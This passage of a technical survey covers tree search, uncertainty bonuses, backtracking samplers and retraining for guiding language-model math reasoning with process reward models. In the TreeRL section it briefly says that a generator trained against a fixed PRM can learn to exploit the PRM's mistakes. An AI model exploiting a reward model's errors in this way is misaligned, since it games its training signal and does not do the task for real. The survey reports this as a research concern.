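RAP took its rewards from the language model itself rather than from a trained PRM. These rewards included the probability the model gave an action, the share of repeated answers that agreed, and the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether a step was correct. On block-stacking planning problems, RAP with a 33B LLaMA model succeeded 64% of the time, while ordinary step-by-step prompting almost always failed.

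*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced these rewards with a trained reward model. Its system evaluates a new step by completing the solution several times and averaging the reward model's scores for the completions. The system reached 70.8% accuracy on a 500-problem MATH set and 34.3% on OlympiadBench, compared with 69.0% and 30.3% for best-of-100. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the UCB bonus, because the framework also includes a calculator and a reward for answers that earlier completions share. That reward works against exploration because it lowers the value of a branch that is the only one to reach the right answer.

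The tree search that Cinquin and colleagues tested took its values only from the PRM's scores for finished solutions. This helps with unusual first steps, because they don't have to score well on their own. It also avoids the early scores, which were the least reliable in their experiments.

### What repeated visits can correct

A visit-count bonus can bring the search back to a branch whose first scores were low. Suppose the PRM's scores for finished solutions contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The error in the average of 16 such scores has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so one unlucky early score has little effect. But if the PRM also undervalues every solution that uses a certain method by 0.1, averaging doesn't remove that error. More visits to a branch that uses the method shrink its bonus, while its estimated value stays too low.

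If the search instead uses the PRM's score for the prefix itself, even the random part of the error remains, and more visits help only if they produce new text.

The bonus also can't lead the search to a step that isn't in the tree. If the generator writes a certain step 5% of the time and the search expands each prefix into four children, the step is missing 81% of the time, and revisiting those four children doesn't add it. Jiang and colleagues try to limit this problem by expanding every node in the first few layers before the main search begins, which gives the generator more chances to propose different early steps.

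Search budgets are also small by the standards of bandit theory. Suppose two steps have constant averages of 0.80 and 0.70. After 100 visits with $c=\sqrt2$, UCT has visited the better step about 61 times and the worse one 39 times. A gap of 0.10 therefore has little effect on how visits are divided, which protects an undervalued branch but takes nearly as much computation as exploring at random. A smaller $c$ saves computation by giving the PRM's scores more influence, but this also increases the effect of its mistakes.

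### Counting ideas instead of wordings

Ordinary UCT keeps a separate visit count for each piece of text. In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example from a real search that had visited one branch eight times and two others once each. UCT treated the two less-visited branches as equally unexplored, although one used the same substitution as the most-visited branch in different words and the other used a product identity.

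They prove that if every inferior approach appears in $m$ equivalent wordings, UCB with separate counts eventually loses $m$ times as much reward as UCB with shared counts. The proof assumes that the best approach has only one wording, as might happen when the generator writes a correct method only once.

They solve this by training a small network to estimate the count. Whenever the search produces a hidden state, the system pairs it with a new list of random values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and trains the network to predict the list from the hidden state. For a state that has occurred $n$ times, the best prediction is the average of its $n$ random lists, and the mean square of that average's entries is about $1/n$. The network makes similar predictions for similar hidden states, so a reworded step gets much of the original's count.

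With the generator held fixed, replacing visit counts with learned counts raised average accuracy on five competition sets from 29.0% to 32.8% for a 7B Qwen2.5 model and from 63.8% to 66.5% for a 4B Qwen3 model. The learned counts only partly reflect how similar the reasoning is. The closeness of two steps' counts had a correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 with the similarity of their embeddings. In a separate test, training the network further on one branch raised the counts of siblings with the same reasoning by 5.5% and lowered those of siblings with different reasoning by 3.2%.

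At test time the network no longer learns, so a branch's count doesn't rise when the search revisits it. The bonus therefore favours reasoning that was uncommon in the generator's training, regardless of what the search has just tried. The rewards came from agreement among answers, not from a PRM. Branches that ended in the majority answer got $+1$ and all others $-1$, so a branch that was alone in reaching the correct answer would have got $-1$.

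Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, use embeddings for the same purpose. Their SearchLLM ranks a step with embedding $\phi$, written as a row of numbers, by its reward plus $\lambda\sigma_t$, where

$$\sigma_t^2=\phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{\top}\Phi}{\sigma^2}+\alpha I\right)^{-1}\phi^{\top}+\sigma^2$$

and $\Phi$ contains the embeddings of the $t$ steps that the search has already expanded. With $\alpha=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$, three expansions of the same step reduce $\sigma_t$ for another copy to 0.36, while an unrelated step keeps a value of 1.05. The bonus measures distance from what the search has expanded, not the PRM's error. A step can be new to the search and easy for the PRM to score, or the reverse.

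SearchLLM beat a majority vote of ten on four of eight test sets and lost on the other four. It solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 against 16.7% for the vote, a difference of two problems, but 83.0% of GSM8K against 87.4%. These results don't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the reward model, which might score unusual solutions low. The reward model's training treated steps from reference solutions as positive examples and the generator's own steps as negative ones, including any that were correct.

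### Deciding whether to generate another step

A search can also explore by asking the generator for more candidates. Cinquin and colleagues treat this as a version of the Pandora's box problem, in which each box costs $c$ to open and the player may keep the best prize found. At each prefix, the search samples a step, records its PRM score and decides whether another sample is worth the cost. It calculates a threshold $m^*$, called a Gittins index, from

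$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,f-m^*)\big]=c$$

where $f$ is the score of a new sample. The search stops once its best score reaches $m^*$.

If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected gain over a score of $m$ would be $(1-m)^2/2$, so the threshold would be $1-\sqrt{2c}$. The search would stop at the first score above 0.68 with $c=0.05$, or above 0.90 with $c=0.005$. The real distribution is unknown, so the method estimates it from the scores so far and updates the threshold as more arrive. One version starts with a low $c$ and raises it as the budget runs out, which encourages exploration early.

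The constant-cost version reached 70.5% accuracy over the 23 problem sets with 90 million generated tokens, and the rising-cost version reached 71.4% with 143 million. Best-of-8 was more accurate than both, reaching 72.7% with 82 million, and both differences were statistically significant. The rule is optimal only if the PRM ranks steps correctly. In the counting example, a threshold of 0.68 would make the search accept the double count scored 0.84 without exploring further. The search explores to find higher scores, so it has no way to detect that a high score is wrong.

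*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* uses the variety of the proposed steps to decide how many more to generate. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of sibling steps. When uncertainty is low, the search keeps only the two highest-scoring siblings and generates two children for each instead of four. The researchers found that most continuations from the same prefix had a similarity above 0.95, so generating the full number of children often produces near-copies.

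With a 32B Qwen model and values based on the model's own confidence, the method reduced the tokens used by Monte Carlo tree search on MATH-500 from about 134,000 per problem to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. With a PRM, the reduction was smaller, from 27,800 tokens to 18,100, and accuracy stayed at 84%. However, siblings can agree because the generator keeps making the same mistake. If it produces the step that works only 5% of the time, going from four children to two lowers the chance of sampling that step from 19% to 10%.

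### A bonus for the PRM's uncertainty

None of these measures describes how far the PRM's score might be from the truth. Song, Ma and colleagues address this with the dropout variance that they also use to recognise unfamiliar text. They begin with two mathematical results about a search that keeps one prefix at each of $T$ steps.

In the first, the search trusts a single PRM score. At each step there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that at least one candidate is out of distribution. When this happens, the search picks the wrong candidate with probability at least $\rho$, and every wrong pick reduces the chance of success by at least $\Delta$. If $V_0$ is the chance of success at the start, then

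$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}]\le V_0-T\varepsilon\rho\Delta$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, $\rho=0.3$ and $\Delta=0.05$, the loss over ten steps is at least three percentage points. This result assumes that the PRM never makes a wrong choice among familiar candidates, which is why all of the loss comes from unfamiliar ones.

In the second, the search scores each candidate with $K_t$ different settings of the PRM's parameters, takes the average, and adds a UCB bonus of $u_t=\sqrt{2\ln t/K_t}$. The expected loss of accuracy then has an upper limit:

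$$V_0-\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}]\le 2\varepsilon\,(u_2+u_3+\dots+u_T)+C$$

where $C$ is a loss that doesn't grow with $T$. If $K_t$ increases in proportion to $t$, the total loss grows no faster than $\varepsilon\sqrt{T\ln T}$, which is slower than the linear loss in the first result.

The bonus depends only on the step number and the number of scores, so at any step it is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their ranking. The improvement comes from averaging more scores. The proof would also work without the bonus, because if every average is within $u$ of the true value, the candidate with the highest average is at most $2u$ worse than the best.

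Averaging helps only if the scores are unbiased, which the proof assumes they are. It can't help a solution method that every plausible setting of the PRM undervalues. The guarantee is also too weak for solutions of ordinary length. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, ten steps and $K_t=t$, it allows a loss of 2.8, but a probability can't fall by more than 1.

### Scoring uncertain steps again

The practical method is more selective than the theory. It scores every candidate seven times with dropout and calls a candidate uncertain if the spread of its scores exceeds a threshold of 0.003. (The paper applies this threshold to the standard deviation, but in its main example the threshold would separate the two steps only if applied to the variance.) An uncertain candidate gets more scoring passes if its average plus a bonus comes within 0.04 of the best stable candidate's average. The search then distributes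 continuations by average score, as REBASE does.

In the reported tests, generating a step took 571 milliseconds and a PRM pass took 32, so the search can re-score a step about 18 times in the time it takes to generate another. With a score variance of 0.032, the average of seven passes has a standard error of 0.07, and 28 passes reduce it to 0.03. Re-scoring can rescue a correct step whose first few scores were low by chance, but not one that the PRM scores low on average.

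Song, Ma and colleagues compared their method with five others, using five generators, three PRMs and budgets of 4 to 256 solutions. With fixed settings, it averaged 70.6% on MATH-500 and 15.9% on AIME 2024. The strongest alternative, DORA, which corrects for duplicates, averaged 68.8% and 13.6%. A version of their method with a small trained controller, which adjusts the thresholds and budgets during the search, reached 17.4% on AIME. They report a MATH-500 average of 73.7% for this version in the text, but the rows of their table average 72.4%.

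On MATH-500, the fixed version beat DORA by an average of 3.2 points with the Math-Shepherd PRM and about 1 point with each of the other two PRMs. This suggests the method helps most when the PRM is weak. Removing the uncertainty estimate lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.7% with a Llama generator and the Math-Shepherd PRM, and from 87.7% to 85.6% with a Qwen generator and PRM. But the version without the estimate used only one PRM pass, so the drop could come from no longer averaging several scores rather than from not knowing which steps were uncertain.

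### Optimism and caution

A bonus would change the ranking if it depended on each candidate's own uncertainty. The main example from Song, Ma and colleagues provides a test. The wrong step scored 0.85 with a variance of 0.032, and the correct one scored 0.76 with a variance of 0.001. If these scores are averages over the dropout passes, three simple rules give the following values:

| Rule | Wrong step | Correct step |
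|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Add one standard deviation | 1.03 | 0.79 |
| Subtract one standard deviation | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Adding an uncertainty bonus makes the mistake worse by widening the wrong step's lead from 0.09 to 0.24. Subtracting more than about 0.61 standard deviations from each average selects the correct step. The published method neither adds a bonus nor subtracts a penalty when it distributes continuations. If re-scoring left the averages unchanged, the wrong step would get 61% of the continuations shared between the two steps.

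Their example of a correct step with unconventional phrasing needs the opposite treatment, because its score was low and uncertain. Song, Ma and colleagues want to use uncertainty to lower suspicious high scores and raise suspicious low ones. Moving uncertain scores toward a typical value can do both, which no fixed bonus or penalty can. Suppose the typical value is 0.5, true values vary around it with a variance of 0.04, and the dropout variance measures the error in each score. The best estimate is then 0.69 for the wrong step and 0.75 for the correct one. An uncertain step scored 0.30 would rise to 0.39 but still rank below most competitors, so this correction is better at lowering undeserved high scores than at raising unusual correct steps enough to be selected.

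*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) develops a related approach that separates uncertainty in the PRM from uncertainty in the generator and adjusts the scores conservatively. It reports better reward predictions and search performance on problems that combine images and text.

Whether optimism is right depends on what further search can reveal. Suppose one prefix has a value of 0.65, and another is equally likely to have a value of 0.3 or 0.9. If the search has to commit now, the certain prefix is better, because the other has an expected value of 0.6. If one more step would reveal the uncertain prefix's true value, trying it first and keeping the better of the two has an expected value of 0.775. This advantage disappears if the PRM would misjudge the extended text in the same way, because the extra step would reveal nothing. Optimism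 therefore makes most sense early in a search, while the alternatives are still available, and for prefixes whose value will become clear. A beam search that deletes the alternatives cannot return to them, so it has to commit at every step.

The final choice among finished solutions should be cautious, because no later step will correct a mistake. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse a reinforcement learning method for rewarding novelty. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on atypical responses, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also selects by a lower confidence bound and proves a limit on how far this choice can fall short of the best one.

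On GSM8K, Yu, Wu and Block found that the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. With the penalty, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.1%. They used a general reward model, not a PRM, and its scores contributed little, since choosing the most typical response without the reward gave 80.3%.

This kind of caution creates, by design, the preference for familiar solutions that was originally suspected to come from limited training data. It raised average accuracy here because high-scoring unfamiliar responses were so often wrong. On a problem that only an unusual method solves, the same penalty would count against the right answer. If such problems were rare, the loss would barely affect average accuracy.

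## Backtracking, rollouts and retraining

Bonuses and diversity penalties are meant to keep a good prefix in the search until its value becomes clear. A search can also correct a wrong score afterwards by erasing steps and trying others, completing a prefix before evaluating it, or retraining the PRM on what it finds.

### A small error at every step

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses a three-letter example to show how small errors build up. The generator writes strings of a, b and c, with each letter equally likely, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The aim is to produce correct strings in the same relative proportions as the generator does, so a and b should be equally common. A value model scores each prefix by its chance of success, but the score is 10% too high whenever the last letter is a.

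Suppose a sampler picks each letter with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the score. It never picks c, because any prefix containing c scores 0. It picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%. In a string of 400 letters, a appears 209.5 times on average instead of 200, a shift of about one standard deviation. The share of strings with at least as many b's as a's falls from 52% to 18%. With 10,000 letters, the shift is nearly five standard deviations.

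Each score is wrong by at most 10%, however long the string, but the distortion grows because the sampler applies the same error again with each letter. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, since every string is still correct. If b stood for an unusual kind of step, the sampler would gradually lose the solutions that use many such steps.

In another example, the score lags one step behind, so it depends on everything except the latest step. All candidates for the next step therefore get the same score, which can't be used to choose between them. One step later, the score shows whether the choice was good, but only a sampler that can backtrack can use this information.

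### A random walk that erases steps

The paper's method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats the possible prefixes as a tree and wanders through it at random. At each move it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it either erases the latest step or adds a new one. From a prefix $s$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{erase})\propto \hat V(s),\qquad P(\text{add }a)\propto \pi(a\mid s)\,\hat V(s,a)$$

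where $\hat V$ is the value model's score and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the generator's probability of writing step $a$ after $s$.

Suppose a prefix scores 0.5 and has two possible next steps. The generator writes one 80% of the time, which scores 0.3, and the other 20% of the time, which scores 0.6. The weights are 0.5 for erasing, 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3) for the common step and 0.12 (0.2 × 0.6) for the rare one, so when the walk moves, it goes back 58% of the time. If the prefix had scored 0.36, the weighted average of its next steps' scores, the walk would go back half the time. The walk therefore tends to go back from an overrated prefix, whose next steps score lower on average.

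If the final score is exactly 1 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, the walk also visits right solutions, in the long run, in the proportions in which the generator writes them. Let $G(s)$ be the probability that the generator writes prefix $s$. In the long run, the walk crosses the link between a prefix and its extension $s'$ equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to $G(s')\hat V(s')$. A finished solution has only one link, to the prefix one step shorter, so the walk visits it in proportion to its own $G\hat V$, which equals $G$ for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. Errors in the scores of unfinished prefixes affect how long the walk takes, but not these proportions. In the three-letter example, a and b become equally common again.

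Unlike flatter weights or repeated scoring, VGB can therefore correct a consistent bias against a method. The main guarantee requires an exact check of finished solutions, and every other score must be within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value. For a solution of $H$ steps, the number of moves is then at most about

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The walk may stop at an unfinished prefix, and repeating it until it stops at a finished solution raises the total to about $H^3$. A modified walk that lingers at finished solutions would bring this back to $H^2$. For ten reasoning steps, these figures are 1,000 and 100, compared with ten moves for a sampler that never goes back.

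The factor $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ can be large when the value model underrates an unusual method. If the model scores a prefix 0.1 when its true value is 0.5, $1+\varepsilon$ is at least 5 and the bound grows by a factor of at least 625. If it scores a viable prefix 0, the walk never enters that part of the tree. When the walk has to sample its candidates, it also needs more computation if the necessary steps are rare. If the only step that works appears once in twenty samples, the computation grows by a factor of at least 20.

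A weaker guarantee applies when errors are small only on average over correct solutions, and it doesn't need an exact final check. But it can exclude a chosen share of correct solutions. With that share at 10%, the guarantee could hold even if VGB never found a method that accounts for 5% of correct solutions. Reducing the share to 4% would multiply the bound on running time by 39.

### Brackets and Python test cases

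The researchers trained a small language model to write balanced strings of square and round brackets, with square brackets making up 80% of the training text. They then had it complete a string that began with 16 round brackets, which it rarely did correctly. A value model trained on 10,000 attempts at this completion guided the search. The table summarises 3,000 completions from each method. Strict selection means choosing the highest-scoring candidate for each token.

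| Method | Accuracy | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided sampling, no backtracking | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Strict selection from 8 candidates | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Strict selection from 32 candidates | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Strict selection from 32 candidates produced the same correct completion repeatedly, while VGB was about as accurate and produced 137 different ones. The momentum version of VGB, which discourages the walk from reversing direction, needed only a fifth as many steps. Guided sampling without backtracking produced nearly as many distinct completions as VGB, and it could have generated 23 strings in the steps VGB took to generate one. It may be the better choice where a program can check the results, as it can with brackets.

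In a second bracket test, all the methods used an exact final check. VGB placed its opening brackets closer to the correct distribution than guided sampling did for all 12 beginnings tested, but the momentum version lost this advantage. Sampling from the generator until it succeeded, which gives exactly the correct distribution, took fewer steps than VGB for two of the 12 beginnings.

For the Python task, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the correct distribution of list lengths better than guided sampling did, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. Only slightly more of its test cases were distinct (37.4% against 37.0%).

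The paper includes no test on mathematics problems, and the texts in its experiments are at most 32 tokens long. The bracket strings were unfamiliar to the generator, but the value model had trained on completions of the same beginning, so the main bracket test doesn't show what happens when the text is unfamiliar to the value model too. Most mathematics problems also lack an exact check at test time. If a PRM scores the finished solutions instead, any bias in its final scores remains in the output.

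In the Python task, VGB's advantage over guided sampling also depended on the value model's inputs. VGB was more accurate when the value model used an average of the generator's hidden states over the whole answer, but not when it used only the last token's hidden state. The researchers suspect that this state mostly reflects recent tokens, which would make earlier mistakes hard to detect. PRMs often compute their score from a single position too, but training can enable them to carry earlier information forward to that position.

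### Returning to old prefixes in mathematics

In *Beyond the Frontier*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) tested backtracking on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Their search keeps every prefix it has written in a pool, with its score, but this alone doesn't make it backtrack. If the search always extends the highest-scoring prefixes, those prefixes stay in the pool and still outrank everything it passed over. Only their own extensions can displace them, so the search never returns to an older alternative.

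Their first method, Subpool Selection, draws a random subset of the pool and extends the highest-scoring prefixes in it. The size of the subset depends on the average PRM score. Suppose the pool holds 40 prefixes with an average score of 0.6, and the search extends eight at a time. The method draws 24 prefixes at random and extends the top eight. The prefix ranked 12th in the full pool has a 46% chance of being extended, but the one ranked 20th has only a 0.4% chance. The method can therefore select a prefix ranked just below the top eight, but it will seldom select one that the PRM badly undervalues.

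Power Backtrack SMC is a particle filter that resamples from old prefixes as well as new ones, and raises the scores to a power that controls how strongly they count. It provides the cleanest test of backtracking because the researchers also ran a version that resampled only the newest prefixes. With a 7B Qwen generator, average accuracy over four test sets was 53.8% with old prefixes and 51.1% without them, and both versions generated about 17,300 tokens per problem. Accuracy was higher with old prefixes on all four sets, although the gain on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30.

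Subpool Selection did slightly better, at 54.7%, compared with 51.6% when the search always extended the highest scorers in the pool. Some of this gain may come from the random draw, since random selection had helped in other experiments. Best-of-32 reached 52.6% with about 50% more tokens. Coverage for 32 independent solutions was 67.0%, so even the best backtracking method returned a wrong answer on many problems that independent sampling could solve.

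Tran and colleagues prove that, with enough particles, Power Backtrack SMC approaches a distribution determined by the generator's probabilities and the PRM's scores. This result is weaker than VGB's because a method that the PRM undervalues is still underrepresented in that distribution. They also didn't examine whether the search returned to prefixes that used unusual methods.

A formal check can decide when to backtrack without learned scores. *LogicTrack* (2026) translates each reasoning step into formal logic and uses a solver to test whether it follows. If a step fails, the language model gets the verified steps and a short account of the error, then writes a new continuation from that point. An unusual inference can pass if it is valid and correctly translated. But the solver can't check whether a valid step is useful, and many problems are hard to put into formal logic.

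### Completing a prefix before scoring it

A search can also complete a prefix and score the completed solution. In the counting example, the last-digit step scored only 0.74, but completing the solution from there would lead directly to 40. The PRM scores that Cinquin and colleagues studied were also more reliable near the end of a solution.

Yu and colleagues tried this with their value model, in searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates. The generator completed each candidate once, and the same value model scored the finished solution. They combined this rollout score $r$ with the prefix's score $v$ as $\lambda r+(1-\lambda)v$. The table shows the increase in how often at least one viable candidate survived, in percentage points over strict ranking by $v$. The last row repeats their result for random selection.

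| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4, absent from training | Level 5, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rollout score ($\lambda=0.5$) | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Three-quarters rollout score ($\lambda=0.75$) | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| Rollout score only ($\lambda=1$) | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Random selection, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |

Mixing the prefix's score into the rollout score made the results worse on all four sets. This suggests that the value model judges finished solutions better than prefixes, but the rollout score may instead work better alone because it makes the eight survivors more varied. A single rollout depends heavily on luck, so near-identical candidates can get very different scores. Random selection, which uses no rollouts, also makes the survivors more varied, and it did better on every set.

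Rollouts add a lot of computation. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the search generates 64 candidates at each one. Without rollouts, it generates 640 steps. If it continues every candidate to a finished solution, it generates 3,520, or 5.5 times as many, and the value model must also score each finished solution. The search could make use of some of this extra computation by keeping the finished solutions as possible answers.

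Like rollout labels, rollout scores penalize a correct approach that the generator can rarely finish. Rollouts help most when a step looks strange but the generator can easily finish the solution from it.

### Retraining on the search's own solutions

Solutions found by search can become training data when the correct answers are known. ReST-MCTS\* uses the known answers to work out which steps in its tree search tend to lead to correct solutions. It then trains both the generator and the model that scores the steps on this information, and searches again. PRIME updates its PRM while the generator is learning, using only whether each finished solution is correct.

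Retraining of this sort should correct overrated steps more easily than underrated ones. If the scorer overrates a wrong approach, the search finishes many solutions that use it, and checking them against the known answers shows that they are wrong. If the scorer underrates a correct approach, the search tends to drop it before there is an answer to check, so the new data contain little evidence of the error.

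The unusual solutions that survive can still help, because their labels come from the answers and not from the old scores, but much depends on how many survive. Suppose an unusual method accounts for 5% of the correct solutions the generator would write unguided, and the search keeps it half as often as familiar methods. Its share of the correct solutions in the new data falls to 2.6%. If the generator learns to write in these proportions and the scorer's bias stays the same, the share falls to 1.3% in the next round. Adding unguided solutions to the training data would limit this loss. At the original 5% share, a hundred correct unguided solutions would have a 99% chance of including at least one that uses the unusual method.

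Some retraining uses no new solutions at all. To counter overcredit bias, Agrawal and colleagues train the PRM on their pairs of good and bad steps from PRM800K, minimising

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{good}}-r_{\text{bad}})$$

where $r$ is the PRM's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The share of wrong steps accepted on PRMBench fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. This changes what the PRM learns from the labelled solutions without adding any new methods to them. Both steps in a pair also follow the same prefix, so the loss doesn't directly teach the PRM to compare different lines of reasoning, as beam search requires.

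### Step rewards from the search tree

In *TreeRL*, Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025) train the generator without a PRM. Instead, they get step rewards from the right and wrong answers in a search tree. They argue that a fixed PRM becomes unreliable as the generator changes during training, and that the generator can learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

The tree starts with several complete solutions. The method finds the tokens the generator gave the lowest probability, returns to the point just before each one and samples new continuations. If the original token had a probability of 5%, a new continuation will start with a different token 95% of the time. The search therefore often compares an unlikely token with a more likely one after the same prefix.

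With six starting solutions, two branching points in each and two new continuations per point, the tree contains 30 solutions. Its coverage on 500 olympiad-level problems was 56.9%, compared with 52.4% for 16 independent solutions, which used 11% fewer tokens. A larger tree covered 71.0% with slightly fewer tokens than 64 independent solutions, which covered 67.4%.

The value $V(s)$ of a step is the share of solutions passing through it that are right. Its reward is

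$$R(s)=\frac{[V(s)-V(\text{root})]+[V(s)-V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $V(\text{root})$ is the share of all solutions that are right, $V(\text{parent})$ is the value of the step before, and $n$ is the number of solutions that pass through $s$. Suppose 40% of all solutions are right, the parent's value is 0.5, and three of the four solutions through a step are right. The reward is $(0.35+0.25)/2$, or 0.30.

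A rare step can earn a large reward if it works. With the same root and parent, a step with only one solution gets 1.1 if that solution is correct and −0.9 if it is wrong. A correct step from which the generator reaches a correct solution only one time in twenty would therefore get an average reward of −0.8, and training would make it even rarer.

Hou and colleagues trained a 14B Qwen model this way, and it averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning with independent solutions. When they trained on only 16 of the 30 solutions per problem, the same number as in ordinary training, the average was about 41.3%. The advantage seems to depend on getting more solutions from a similar number of tokens, and the step rewards alone may not be enough. Building the trees also took about twice as long as independent sampling.

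TreeRL avoids a PRM's biases, but its training data still come from its own generator. Branching at unlikely tokens produces more solutions, but the researchers did not check whether these used more methods. Branching can't add a method that the generator never writes, so that method would have to come from another source, such as human solutions or a different model.
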